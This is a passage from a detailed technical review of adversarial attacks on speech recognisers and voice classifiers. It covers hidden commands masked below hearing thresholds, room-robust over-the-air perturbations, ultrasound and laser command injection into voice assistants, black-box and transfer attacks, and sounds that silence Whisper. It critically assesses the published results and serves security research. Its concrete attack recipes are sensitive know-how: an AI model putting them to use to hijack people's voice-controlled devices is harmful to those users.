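In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues had already used MP3-style thresholds to attack Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Kaldi's network estimates which speech sound each frame contains, and a separate search then finds the most likely sentence.

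At every step, their method multiplies the gradient at each time and frequency by a factor between 0 and 1, instead of using a penalty term. The factor is small where the perturbation is close to the threshold. A setting λ controls how many decibels the perturbation may exceed the threshold by. Before these steps, the method uses *forced alignment* to find where in the recording each sound of the target fits best.

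Hiding the perturbation made the attack less accurate. After 500 steps without masking, Kaldi's output had a word error rate of 1.4% against the target text. With masking and a λ of 20 dB, the rate rose to 64%, and forced alignment lowered it to 36%. Longer searches of up to 5,000 steps, with a λ of 40 dB, produced the exact target in 98 of 100 attacks on speech. That λ is very permissive, although the average excess over the threshold in a similar test was only 6.5 dB, against 10.1 dB with no masking. Running 500 steps on a ten-second clip took under two minutes on a desktop processor.

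In a soundproofed room, 22 people transcribed clips with and without a hidden command. Their word error rate was 12.6% in both cases, and nobody picked up any of the hidden text. This test measured whether people could follow the original words, so they may well have heard noise too. In a second test, of sound quality, 27 listeners rated the masked versions above the unmasked ones but usually below the original. For one clip of birdsong, they could barely tell the difference. Schönherr and colleagues recommend hiding commands in music or birdsong rather than speech, since the attacker then has no original words to suppress.

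### What a room does to a perturbation

All of these files went directly into the recogniser. Playing them through the air changes the sound, because the loudspeaker and microphone alter the balance of frequencies, the room adds echoes, and the microphone also picks up background noise. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that a timing shift of less than a millisecond can also disable perturbations whose peak is under 0.002 of full scale, or about 66 on the 16-bit scale.

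A *room impulse response* describes the echoes. It is what a microphone would record if a loudspeaker played one extremely short click: the direct sound first, then weaker and weaker reflections. Every sample of a recording acts like such a click, so the sound that arrives is a sum of delayed copies:

xᵣ(n) = Σₘ x(m) · r(n − m)

Here r is the impulse response. The operation is a *convolution*, and its short form is x ∗ r.

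Suppose a single echo travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound and arrives 10 milliseconds later at half the amplitude. At 1,000 hertz, the delay is exactly ten cycles, so the echo reinforces the direct sound and raises the amplitude to 1.5 times that of the direct sound alone. At 1,050 hertz, the delay is ten and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and reduces the amplitude to 0.5 times. Two parts of a perturbation that started out equally strong now differ in amplitude by a factor of three. Moving the microphone changes which frequencies the echo strengthens or weakens.

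### Averaging over many rooms

An attacker who doesn't know the room can optimise for many rooms at once:

minimise 𝔼ᵣ[ℓ((x + δ) ∗ r, t)] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The symbol 𝔼ᵣ stands for the average over randomly chosen rooms. At each step, the program randomly picks a room size, positions for the loudspeaker and microphone, and a reverberation time (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB). It simulates the room's echoes, applies them to the adversarial example and computes the gradient through the result. Over thousands of steps, changes that help in most rooms add up, while changes that help in only one tend to cancel out. This technique, called *expectation over transformation*, was first used in image recognition, where it produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle from almost every angle.

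Qin and colleagues optimised perturbations over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them on 100 others. They first looked for a perturbation that worked in one random room, then raised the cap on its amplitude by 300 or 400 on the 16-bit scale and required it to work in ten random rooms at a time. For a third version, they then added the masking penalty.

| Version | Exact target in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise | Judged different from the clean clip |
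|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 0% | 23% | 24% |
| Optimised over rooms | 63% (cap raised by 300), 65% (by 400) | 100% | 95% |
| Optimised over rooms, then masked | 50% | 83% | 71% |

Carlini and Wagner's examples also scored 0%. The rooms made even clean speech harder to recognise, and Lingvo got only 31% of clean sentences entirely right, so a success rate above 60% is high.

The 50% for the combined attack may overstate its success rate. Masking failed for 19% of the examples, because they could no longer fool the system in eight out of ten rooms at any point in the search. If the 50% covers only the remaining 81%, as the paper's wording suggests, the rate for all examples is about 40%. Also, 83% of listeners heard noise in the combined examples, compared with 6% for clean clips in the same study. Masking did help a little, since people found the masked version less distorted than the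 unmasked one in 91% of comparisons.

No loudspeaker played any of these examples, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not yet fully work over the air.

### Does masking survive the echoes?

Qin and colleagues compute the masking threshold from the clean recording, although the listener hears it after the room has changed it. They justify this with an equation in which the room multiplies the gap between perturbation and threshold. As printed, that can't be right, because the gap is in decibels. A room multiplies amplitudes, which in decibels is an addition:

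p_δ(k) in the room ≈ p_δ(k) + 20 · log₁₀|R(k)|

where |R(k)| is the factor by which the room strengthens frequency k. The recording gets the same addition at the same frequency. If the masker is close by in frequency, the threshold moves by nearly the same amount as the perturbation, and the gap stays about the same. The conclusion therefore roughly holds, for a simpler reason than the one in the paper. (With powers instead of decibels, the product is correct if it uses |R(k)|².)

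It holds only roughly because a room can treat neighbouring frequencies differently. In the echo example, a masker at 1,050 hertz loses 6 dB and a perturbation at 1,000 hertz gains 3.5 dB, so a perturbation that was 5 dB below the threshold would end up about 4.5 dB above it. Echoes longer than the 128-millisecond window also cause error, because they carry the perturbation into moments when the recording may be too quiet to mask it.

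The noise was audible to 83% of listeners, probably for the simpler reason that the masking term is a penalty rather than a strict limit, and the program lowers its weight whenever the attack fails. An attack that needs a strong perturbation to work when played in a room will leave some of it above the masking threshold.

### Tests with real loudspeakers

Yuan and colleagues hid commands in songs, which people play aloud and share widely. They had a synthetic voice speak the command, noted the sequence of speech sounds that Kaldi's network detected, and altered the song until the network produced the same sequence. To prepare the songs for playback, they added random noise while making these alterations, but did not simulate echoes.

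In a meeting room 16 metres long, they played two commands through three loudspeakers to an iPhone 1.5 metres away and had Kaldi transcribe the phone's recordings. The success rate, measured as the share of words Kaldi got right, ranged from 60% to 96%. One of the commands was to call a nine-digit number, so it would fail if Kaldi got even one digit wrong.

The signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 dB, so the perturbation had more than 80% of the song's amplitude. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal, but none could make out a command. 40% thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or sounded like a radio, and 2% thought it was part of the song. Yuan and colleagues also broadcast a song by FM radio and uploaded another to YouTube. In both cases, a phone app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK recognised the command "open the door".

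In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) attacked DeepSpeech and simulated echoes by averaging the loss over 615 impulse responses from real rooms. They also added random noise and restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz. They hid three short phrases ("hello world", "open the door" and "ok google") in two four-second music clips. For all six combinations, they found a file that worked ten times out of ten, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and through a radio. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 0.2 to 13.4 dB.

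For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and kept the quietest one that never failed. A file that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so the 100% success rate may overstate how reliable some of the chosen files are. An attacker would also need to run these tests in a similar room.

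Their test of the separate ingredients is more informative because it shows that simulating echoes with impulse responses made the attack on the Bach clip much quieter. Without the impulse responses, the attack still worked, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 9.3 to −4.2 dB, which means the perturbation was stronger than the music. Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal in the final clips, and none could identify the phrase without a list of choices.

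In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) attacked Kaldi without access to the room where the audio would be played. They optimised the examples using simulated rooms up to 15 metres long, then played 20 examples five times each in a real laboratory, about 3 metres from the microphone. At most 5 of the 20 produced the exact target. With hearing thresholds added, 2 of 20 worked when the simulated echoes were longer, and none worked when they were shorter. One example also worked when played from outside an office with the door open.

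These rates are low, but an attacker can compute a batch of examples in advance and keep the best. The same experiments compared simulations of generic rooms with simulations fitted to the laboratory. The generic simulations produced more successful attacks for speech (5 against 2) but fewer for music and birdsong (1 against 4). The claim that an attacker gains nothing from knowing the room is therefore supported more by word error rates than by successful attacks.

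*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) combined masking with playback, but only in an anechoic chamber, a laboratory room that absorbs echoes. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) mentions an earlier attack that worked at up to 6 metres without a direct path from loudspeaker to microphone. Attackers can also replace simulated rooms with a trained model, such as the network described in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which predicts how a recording will sound after a particular loudspeaker and microphone have processed it. Some attacks on audio language models shape the perturbation itself as reverberation.

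### The 2026 attack on wav2vec 2.0

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, from March 2026, combines most of these ideas. Its loss is the CTC loss plus λ times the perturbation's excess over the masking threshold. Every step runs the example through more than 700 simulated rooms and a filter that imitates the loudspeaker and microphone, and shifts it randomly in time. λ starts at zero and rises each time the attack works in every room.

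| Simulated during the search | λ | Exact target in ten plays | Word error rate | Hours to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 44% | 1.0 |
| Everything | 0.15 | 4 | 9% | 11.5 |
| No loudspeaker or microphone filter | 0.15 | 2 | 20% | 8.2 |
| No time shifts | 0.15 | 1 | 24% | 5.0 |
| No rooms | 0.15 | 0 | 87% | 1.1 |

Room simulation clearly matters most. The differences between one, two and four successes are too small to rank the other ingredients, especially since each row comes from a single audio file played ten times. The paper also doesn't report the distance between the speaker and the laptop.

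Masking seemed to make the attack more reliable, which surprised its author, Alexey Protopopov, but the longer search may have been the cause. With λ at zero, the search stops the first time all the rooms give the right text, so the example has only just succeeded. Reaching a λ of 0.15 took more than ten times as long, and the search had to succeed in all the rooms repeatedly along the way. A run of the same length without masking would show whether the masking or the longer search was responsible. Listeners still heard the perturbation as noise, and the number of steps grew exponentially with λ, so Protopopov gave up on making the perturbation inaudible.

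An attacker who only wants to make the transcript wrong has an easier task. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters speech features and rebuilds the sound from them. When the altered speech was played to smartphones in one indoor setup, the word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for clean speech played the same way.

### Commands on ultrasound

Attackers can avoid the problem of audible noise by using frequencies that people can't hear at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, take an ordinary voice command m(t) and use it to vary the strength of a tone above 20,000 hertz:

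s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πf_c t)

where f_c is the frequency of the tone. A perfect microphone would turn this into an ultrasonic electrical signal, and a filter would then remove it. Real microphones are slightly non-linear. Their output also contains a small multiple B of the square of the input:

output = A · s(t) + B · s(t)²

The square of a cosine is ½ plus another cosine at twice the frequency, so the low-frequency part of B · s² is:

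B · (½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²)

The middle term is the command at its normal pitch. The filter comes after the microphone, and by then the command is already in the range that the filter lets through. The last term distorts the command somewhat, but the recogniser can still transcribe it.

The recogniser correctly transcribes a command that people in the room can't hear, so these attacks differ from the usual adversarial examples, which cause it to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested seven recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, on 16 kinds of device. They used inaudible commands to start a FaceTime call, switch a phone to airplane mode and manipulate an Audi's navigation system.

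The range is short. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives DolphinAttack a maximum range of about 1.75 metres. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. More power doesn't help much, because loudspeakers are non-linear too and begin to emit the command audibly. Splitting the signal among several loudspeakers reduces this leak, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) cites such an array with a range of 7.6 metres. Hardware can also block the attack. Yuan and colleagues give the example of the iPhone 6 Plus, whose microphone suppresses ultrasound.

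### Lasers

Microphones respond to light as well. *Light Commands* (2020) describes how a laser produces the electrical signal of a voice command in a microphone when its brightness varies with the command's sound wave. The attack worked on Facebook's Portal and on devices with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and it worked through closed windows. The paper reports a range of 110 metres when a telephoto lens focused the beam, which was the longest distance available for safe testing.

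*LaserAdv* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used the laser to send a perturbation instead of a full command. The perturbation is sent while the victim is speaking and changes the recogniser's output. Since nobody can hear light, the perturbation can be strong without being masked. The attacker can't predict the victim's words, so the search for a perturbation averages over many spoken commands, delays, rooms and recordings of the laser's effect on microphones. Microphones respond to the laser about five times as strongly at 100 hertz as at 4,000 hertz, so the attack boosts the high frequencies in advance.

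The equipment, a 5-milliwatt laser diode with its driver and battery, cost less than $20. Neither attack used a telephoto lens in this comparison:

| Distance | Light Commands | LaserAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50% | 100% |
| 40 m | 25% | 100% |
| 60 m | 15% | 95% |
| 80 m | 5% | 80% |
| 100 m | not reported | 65% |
| 120 m | not reported | 15% |

The long-range tests used a bare microphone chip, whose opening is larger than a phone's. The tests on a phone went up to 5 metres. A loudspeaker right beside the microphone played the victim's words, and the attackers used a telescope to aim.

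Newer devices remain vulnerable to lasers. In *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) attacked 29 devices, including an iPhone 15 and the control panel of a Tesla Model Y. Their equipment is small enough for a drone to carry, which would let an attacker look for a clear line of sight to a microphone inside a building.

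## Attacks without access to the model

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's parameters, which phone makers and online transcription services keep secret. An attacker without them can *query* the target, sending it slightly different sounds and building on those that bring the output closer to what the attacker wants. This takes many queries, and the target usually has to return a numerical score for each one. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a *surrogate*, a model whose parameters are public, and rely on the perturbation also working on the target. The attacker then sends the target only the finished audio, but the attack fails unless the two models share a weakness.

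### Searching by query

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into words such as "yes", "no" and "stop". It returns a probability for every word, and their attack uses nothing else. It is a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection:

1. Create a population of candidates by adding random noise to some of the clip's samples. The noise affects only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits, so no sample changes by more than 255.
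2. Score each candidate by the probability that the network gives to the target word. Stop if the target word is now the most likely one.
3. Pick pairs of parents at random, favouring high scores, and mix each pair's samples into a child.
4. Add a little random noise to the children and return to step 2.

Alzantot and colleagues tried to turn 500 clips into each of nine wrong words. Of the 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded within the 500-round limit, and the median time was 37 seconds. When 23 listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, they chose the original word 89% of the time and the target word 0.6% of the time. The listeners reported only which word they heard, so the test didn't measure whether they noticed noise. If a recording peaks at 10,000, a change of 255 is 32 dB below the peak, about the same as Carlini and Wagner's average.

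An attacker can also use queries to estimate the gradient. The direct way is to change one sample by a small amount h and see how much the loss ℓ changes:

∂ℓ/∂xᵢ ≈ [ℓ(x + h·eᵢ) − ℓ(x)] / h

where eᵢ is a signal that is 1 at sample i and 0 everywhere else. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so a single gradient takes 80,001 queries. It is cheaper to change all the samples at once in m random directions uⱼ:

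gradient ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ uⱼ · [ℓ(x + h·uⱼ) − ℓ(x − h·uⱼ)] / 2h

Estimating the gradient from 50 directions takes 100 queries, but the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about √(50 / 80,000) = 0.025, where 1 would be perfect. The search can still make progress with many small steps, but 5,000 steps would take 500,000 queries. An online service could charge for these, limit them or detect the stream of nearly identical clips.

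Both methods also need a score. If a service returns only text, most small changes to the sound don't change the output, so they provide no information to guide the search. Some services return a little more: *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) checked the five best transcriptions from Microsoft's Bing speech service.

Evolutionary search can also be used on speech longer than a single word. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems Using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2019) used it for targeted and untargeted attacks on DeepSpeech and Kaldi.

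### Transferring a chosen sentence

Black-box attacks on image recognition usually rely on transfer, where examples made to fool one model also fool another. *SoK* (2020), a survey by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, reports that attempts to do this with gradient-based attacks on speech systems mostly failed. In the survey's own experiments, targeted examples did not transfer at all, even between DeepSpeech 2 models trained with the same settings.

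*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* disputes the idea that transfer depends most on how similar the models are. It argues that the examples that failed to transfer fitted one model too closely, and that more robust perturbations would transfer. Its evidence includes the songs that Yuan and colleagues made robust to noise, which transferred from Kaldi to iFLYTEK's app. However, those perturbations were nearly as strong as the music, so their success is little evidence that quiet attacks would transfer.

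Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, got much quieter targeted examples to transfer to models including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and similar ones. These models first learn from unlabelled speech through *self-supervised* pretraining, typically by predicting hidden parts of a recording from the rest.

Olivier and colleagues made 85 examples from audiobook clips, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. They changed Carlini and Wagner's attack to keep the perturbation from fitting one model too closely:

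- They added up the losses of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.
- They left *dropout* on, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. In a test without dropout, the surrogate's loss fell faster, but the examples no longer transferred.
- They ran 10,000 steps and kept the perturbation that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec.

Their targeted score is 1 minus the word error rate against the target sentence. A score of 80% therefore means that roughly four in five words were right, not that 80% of attempts produced the whole sentence.

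| Target's self-supervised pretraining | Models | Targeted score | Word error rate against the true text |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same kind of audiobook data as the surrogates | 6 | 50–81% | 100% or more |
| On other or additional data | 2 | 20–22% | 100% or more |
| None | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

To check that pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained two wav2vec 2.0 models without it. This time they scored attacks by matching characters, a measure on which two unrelated sentences already reach 15–20%. Attacks between pretrained models scored 25–47%, while attacks between a pretrained model and one without pretraining scored 11% at most. The lower accuracy of the models without pretraining doesn't explain the difference, because attacks on a pretrained model of similar accuracy still scored about 43%.

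Their explanation is that a precise target requires the two models to have a lot in common, since there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words and the attacker needs exactly one. When the target was only a transcript beginning with "But", 18% of the examples transferred between small models with no self-supervised pretraining. They suspect that pretraining makes models learn the same features, because predicting the sound itself requires almost all of the features, while transcription requires only some. They did not directly measure how much the features overlap.

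### Private copies of public models

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this secrecy helps against an untargeted attack. They computed perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB on four public models, then tried them on copies they had fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The attack never queried the copies.

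The average word error rate of the fine-tuned copies rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The character error rate was lower, at 48.3%, because many of the wrong words still contained some correct letters. The same perturbations caused an average word error rate of 136% on the public models, so fine-tuning gave some protection, but not enough to keep the transcripts usable. Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech didn't stop the attacks from transferring. Nafez and colleagues also propose a training method that makes fine-tuned copies more resistant.

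### Changing learned features instead of samples

Transfer is harder when the target isn't a copy of the surrogate. One possible reason is that a perturbation of individual samples exploits details that matter only to the surrogate. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* therefore changes features that a self-supervised model has learned, and then rebuilds the sound:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

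Here E is WavLM, which turns the recording into a list of features for each frame, and V is a *vocoder*, a network that turns such features back into sound. Unlike elsewhere, δ changes the features rather than the samples. The attacker feeds the rebuilt sound to Whisper-small, the surrogate, and passes the gradient back through the vocoder to δ. The loss rewards transcription errors and penalises features that jump from frame to frame and too much energy above 6,000 hertz, both common signs of bad synthesis. Making the clip takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds of computing.

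The attack caused a word error rate of 75% on Whisper-small, slightly less than the 79% of the best attack on samples. The same clips caused error rates of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT, none of which the attack had used. These rates were well above those of the other attacks in the comparison. Clips rebuilt by the vocoder without the attack loss had an error rate of only 6.6%, so the vocoder alone did not cause the errors.

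Ten volunteers heard no difference in 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips. Qin and colleagues' listeners recognised identical pairs at about the same rate, although the two tests used different audio and instructions. The ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.5%.

### Shuffling speech sounds

In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that different recognisers share. They cut every speech sound into three pieces and shuffled the pieces, but kept the sounds in order. The word error rate rose from 2% to 20% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 2% to 24% for a Conformer. They concluded that recognisers rely mainly on patterns shorter than a single speech sound. The evidence is weaker for CRDNN, a third recogniser that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, because its error rate rose from 3% to 47%.

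Their attack uses these short patterns by adding gradients from three shuffled copies at every step:

g = ∇ℓ(x + δ) + ⅓ · Σₘ ∇ℓ(shuffleₘ(x + δ))

Like averaging over simulated rooms, this favours changes that help in every arrangement.

Deng and colleagues computed the perturbations on wav2vec 2.0. Compared with the same kind of attack without shuffling, shuffling raised the word error rate from 12% to 25% on the Conformer and from 16% to 26% on CRDNN. Another method reached 30% on CRDNN. These results are modest for such loud perturbations, which were capped at 0.03 of full scale, or 983 on the 16-bit scale. The error rate on wav2vec 2.0 itself was 170%.

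### Guessing the next words

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech has to produce the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict those words. The system transcribes one to four seconds of speech, and Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, predicts up to 15 more tokens. A generator network then takes the audio and the text and produces three seconds of perturbation with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Xie and colleagues trained this generator to raise the CTC loss of wav2vec 2.0.

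In the best case, the word error rate rose from 2% to 36%. That result assumes no delay between listening and attacking, but the system needs 0.6 seconds on average to produce a perturbation. Averaging the published results over the four listening times shows how much the delay matters:

| Delay | Error rate with text | Error rate with audio only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% |
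| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% |

With a realistic delay, the text adds only two or three percentage points, and the reason it helps is unclear. When Xie and colleagues replaced the guess with wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of the upcoming words, the best result fell from 36% to 24%, so guessing correctly can't be the whole explanation.

The perturbations transferred between the two self-supervised models. A generator trained against wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%, and one trained against HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate from about 2% to as much as 12%.

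### One sound for many recordings

A universal perturbation avoids the need to guess. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* uses one that covers the whole recording. Universal perturbations also work against speaker recognition, but they can't exploit the weak points of a particular sentence. Xie and colleagues computed one for comparison, and with no delay it raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 to only 14% on average.

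The sound that silences Whisper is far more effective because it only has to trigger the end-of-text token. Raina and colleagues look for the segment s that makes this token the most likely first output across all J training clips:

maximise Πⱼ P(first token = end | s ⊕ xⱼ) subject to ‖s‖ ≤ 0.02

The symbol ⊕ means that s plays first and the clip follows, and ‖s‖ is the magnitude of the largest sample in s. In practice, the program minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, so each step follows the average gradient over a batch of clips. The segment has only 10,240 samples, too few to overfit the training clips, so it also works on new speech.

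Raina and colleagues trained the segments on audiobooks, but the segments also made Whisper output no text for at least 92% of clips from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings. They worked less well when Whisper had to translate speech into English instead of transcribing it. The smallest model still output no text for at least 94% of clips, but the medium-sized one did so for only 11% to 51%, depending on the language.

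Computing a segment took between half an hour and eight and a half hours on an A100 GPU. The computation requires the model's parameters, but Whisper's are public, so a service that runs an unmodified Whisper is exposed even if it never reveals which model it uses. The attacker would only have to guess the right version.

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* lets the token appear anywhere in the first few positions instead of requiring it to come first. The attack then suppresses only part of the transcript, but the sound can be quieter.

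### Transcripts that don't end

*MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps Whisper from ending its transcript. The overlong transcript is wrong and also wastes time and computing power. The attack is white-box and needs a new perturbation for every recording.

The attack has two stages. For the first 50 steps, it only makes the correct transcript less likely. It then minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the probability of the end-of-text token at the last position minus the probability of the next most likely token. The second pushes Whisper towards its own current transcript, written twice in a row without an end-of-text token. The attack doubles this text every ten steps, so a target of 20 tokens can become 40, then 80, then 160. Repetition is easy to induce because each repeated sentence makes the decoder more likely to produce it again.

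Gao and colleagues tested the attack on 500 audiobook clips with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB. The average transcript grew from 22 tokens to between 214 and 301, depending on the model. One transcript repeated "and her voice" more than 100 times. The word error rate ranged from 91% for the smallest model to 54% for the largest. Gao and colleagues cut each transcript to the length of the correct text before counting errors, so the repetition didn't inflate these figures.

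Both stages contribute to the attack. On a second set of clips, leaving out the first stage lowered the smallest model's word error rate from 91% to 28% but hardly changed the length of its transcripts. Leaving out the doubling shortened the transcripts from 297 tokens to 121.

### Where transfer fails

A sound segment that makes one version of Whisper produce an empty transcript did not have this effect on the other versions tested. Raina and colleagues tried the segment for the smallest model on three larger ones and the segment for the medium-sized model on three smaller ones, and none of the transcripts came out empty. Unlike a word such as "boy", the end-of-text token has no sound that every model must learn, so each model can represent it differently.

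Training on several models at once helped only a little. A segment trained on four English-only versions silenced the smallest and largest on at least 95% of clips, but never silenced the two in between.

Differences in architecture can also block an attack. The perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT left Whisper-small's word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. The researchers suggest that Whisper's decoder uses the surrounding words to make up for damaged sounds. Whisper's spectrogram input may also contribute. The feature-based attack did transfer in the other direction, from Whisper to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but it altered whole clips and optimised each one separately, so it's unclear whether the direction or the method explains the different result.

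Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence remains much harder than causing errors. All four of the 2026 transfer attacks are untargeted, so they could ruin a transcript but not make a phone carry out a particular command. The researchers tested them on open models they ran themselves. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* proposes future tests on commercial services and on recognisers that transcribe live speech.

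## Fooling classifiers of emotion, gender and speaker through the raw waveform

Speech software also includes classifiers that verify a speaker's identity or look for anger, lies or signs of illness. In 2017, Gong and Poellabauer, at the University of Notre Dame, posted an attack on such classifiers that was, as far as they knew, the first of its kind. They warn that a burglar could use such an attack to get past a voice-operated lock.

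### Why change the samples

Some earlier attacks on speech recognisers perturbed features such as MFCCs and rebuilt the audio from them, which also adds distortion. Gong and Poellabauer measured this added distortion by reproducing a 2017 MFCC attack by Iter, Huang and Jermann. Even with no perturbation, rebuilding distorted the audio as much as Gong and Poellabauer's own waveform attack would at ε = 0.101, where ε is the amount by which each sample changes. Their waveform attack reduced the emotion classifiers to chance accuracy at ε = 0.02, and all their classifiers at ε = 0.08.

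They also argue that the two approaches solve different problems. Most features aren't proportional to the amplitude of the sound, so a small change in the features can require a large change in the samples. The smallest perturbation of the features may therefore be far from the quietest one.

These are good reasons to perturb samples, but they apply whether or not the target model takes samples as input. Carlini and Wagner perturbed samples to attack DeepSpeech, which uses MFCCs. Better methods of rebuilding sound have also weakened the first objection. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* rebuilds speech from learned features. On recognisers not used to create it, the attack caused a word error rate that was on average 26.6 percentage points higher than the strongest attack on samples did.

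### The target and the attack

Gong and Poellabauer attack a model they call WaveRNN, which is unrelated to a speech synthesiser of the same name. They based it on a model described in *Adieu Features?* by Trigeorgis, Ringeval and colleagues. That model estimates from raw samples how excited and how positive a speaker sounds. Its excitement estimates scored 0.69 for agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, while the best model with hand-designed features scored 0.38.

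WaveRNN takes six seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, or 96,000 numbers, scaled between 0 and 1. It splits them into 150 frames of 640 samples. Eight convolutional layers, which slide filters 40 values wide along their input, process each frame separately. After each convolutional layer, a pooling step keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values. An LSTM layer with 64 units then processes the 150 results in order, and the network outputs one label for the whole recording.

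The attack is the fast gradient sign method. Gong and Poellabauer applied it twice, as a short form of the *basic iterative method* that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced for images:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, y is the correct label, and "clip" brings every value back to within ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 256 per step, and took 20 steps when ε was 16 levels. With only two steps, the attacker corrects the direction once. Gong and Poellabauer don't give their step size or mention clipping. If they took two steps of size ε without clipping, some samples moved by as much as 2ε.

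### Do 96,000 small changes add up?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method and used a linear model to explain why it works. A neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the effects point the same way:

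change in activation = ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight.

Gong and Poellabauer apply this formula to speech and call it the *accumulation effect*. For a neuron that takes in the entire waveform, with ε = 0.02 and n = 96,000, the activation would change by 1,920 times m. They conclude that speech is especially vulnerable because a 30-second recording can have more than a million samples.

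WaveRNN has no such neuron. Each filter in its first layer covers 40 samples, so the same ε can change the filter's activation by at most 0.8 times m. The attacker can't reach this maximum for all the filters at once, because each of the 32 filters covers a given sample at up to 40 positions, and a change that raises one activation will lower others.

The argument works better for the network as a whole. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that a small perturbation of this kind raises the loss by about:

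ε · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to sample i. This sum covers all 96,000 samples, however narrow the filters are, so the effects do accumulate.

However, they accumulate more slowly than the first formula suggests, because a neuron with more inputs usually starts training with smaller weights. Otherwise the activations would grow from layer to layer. The typical weight shrinks like 1/√n, so ε · m · n grows like √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for common feedforward networks before training. To test trained networks, they enlarged images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and vulnerability still grew with the square root of the number of inputs. Strong adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

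The difference is large for long recordings. Thirty seconds of audio at 44,100 samples per second contains 13.8 times as many samples as WaveRNN's input, but √n is only 3.7 times as large. Even 3.7 is a rough guide, because the proof doesn't cover recurrent networks and enlarging an image is more like raising a recording's sampling rate than making it longer.

### Gradients that vanish

Gong and Poellabauer did not use WaveRNN's own gradient for the attack because it was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, or the first 3.75 seconds of a six-second recording. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) had already attacked text classifiers by passing gradients back through a recurrent network, but with long recordings most of the gradient disappears on the way.

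They explain this with the simplest recurrent network. Its state at frame t depends on the new input and on the previous state:

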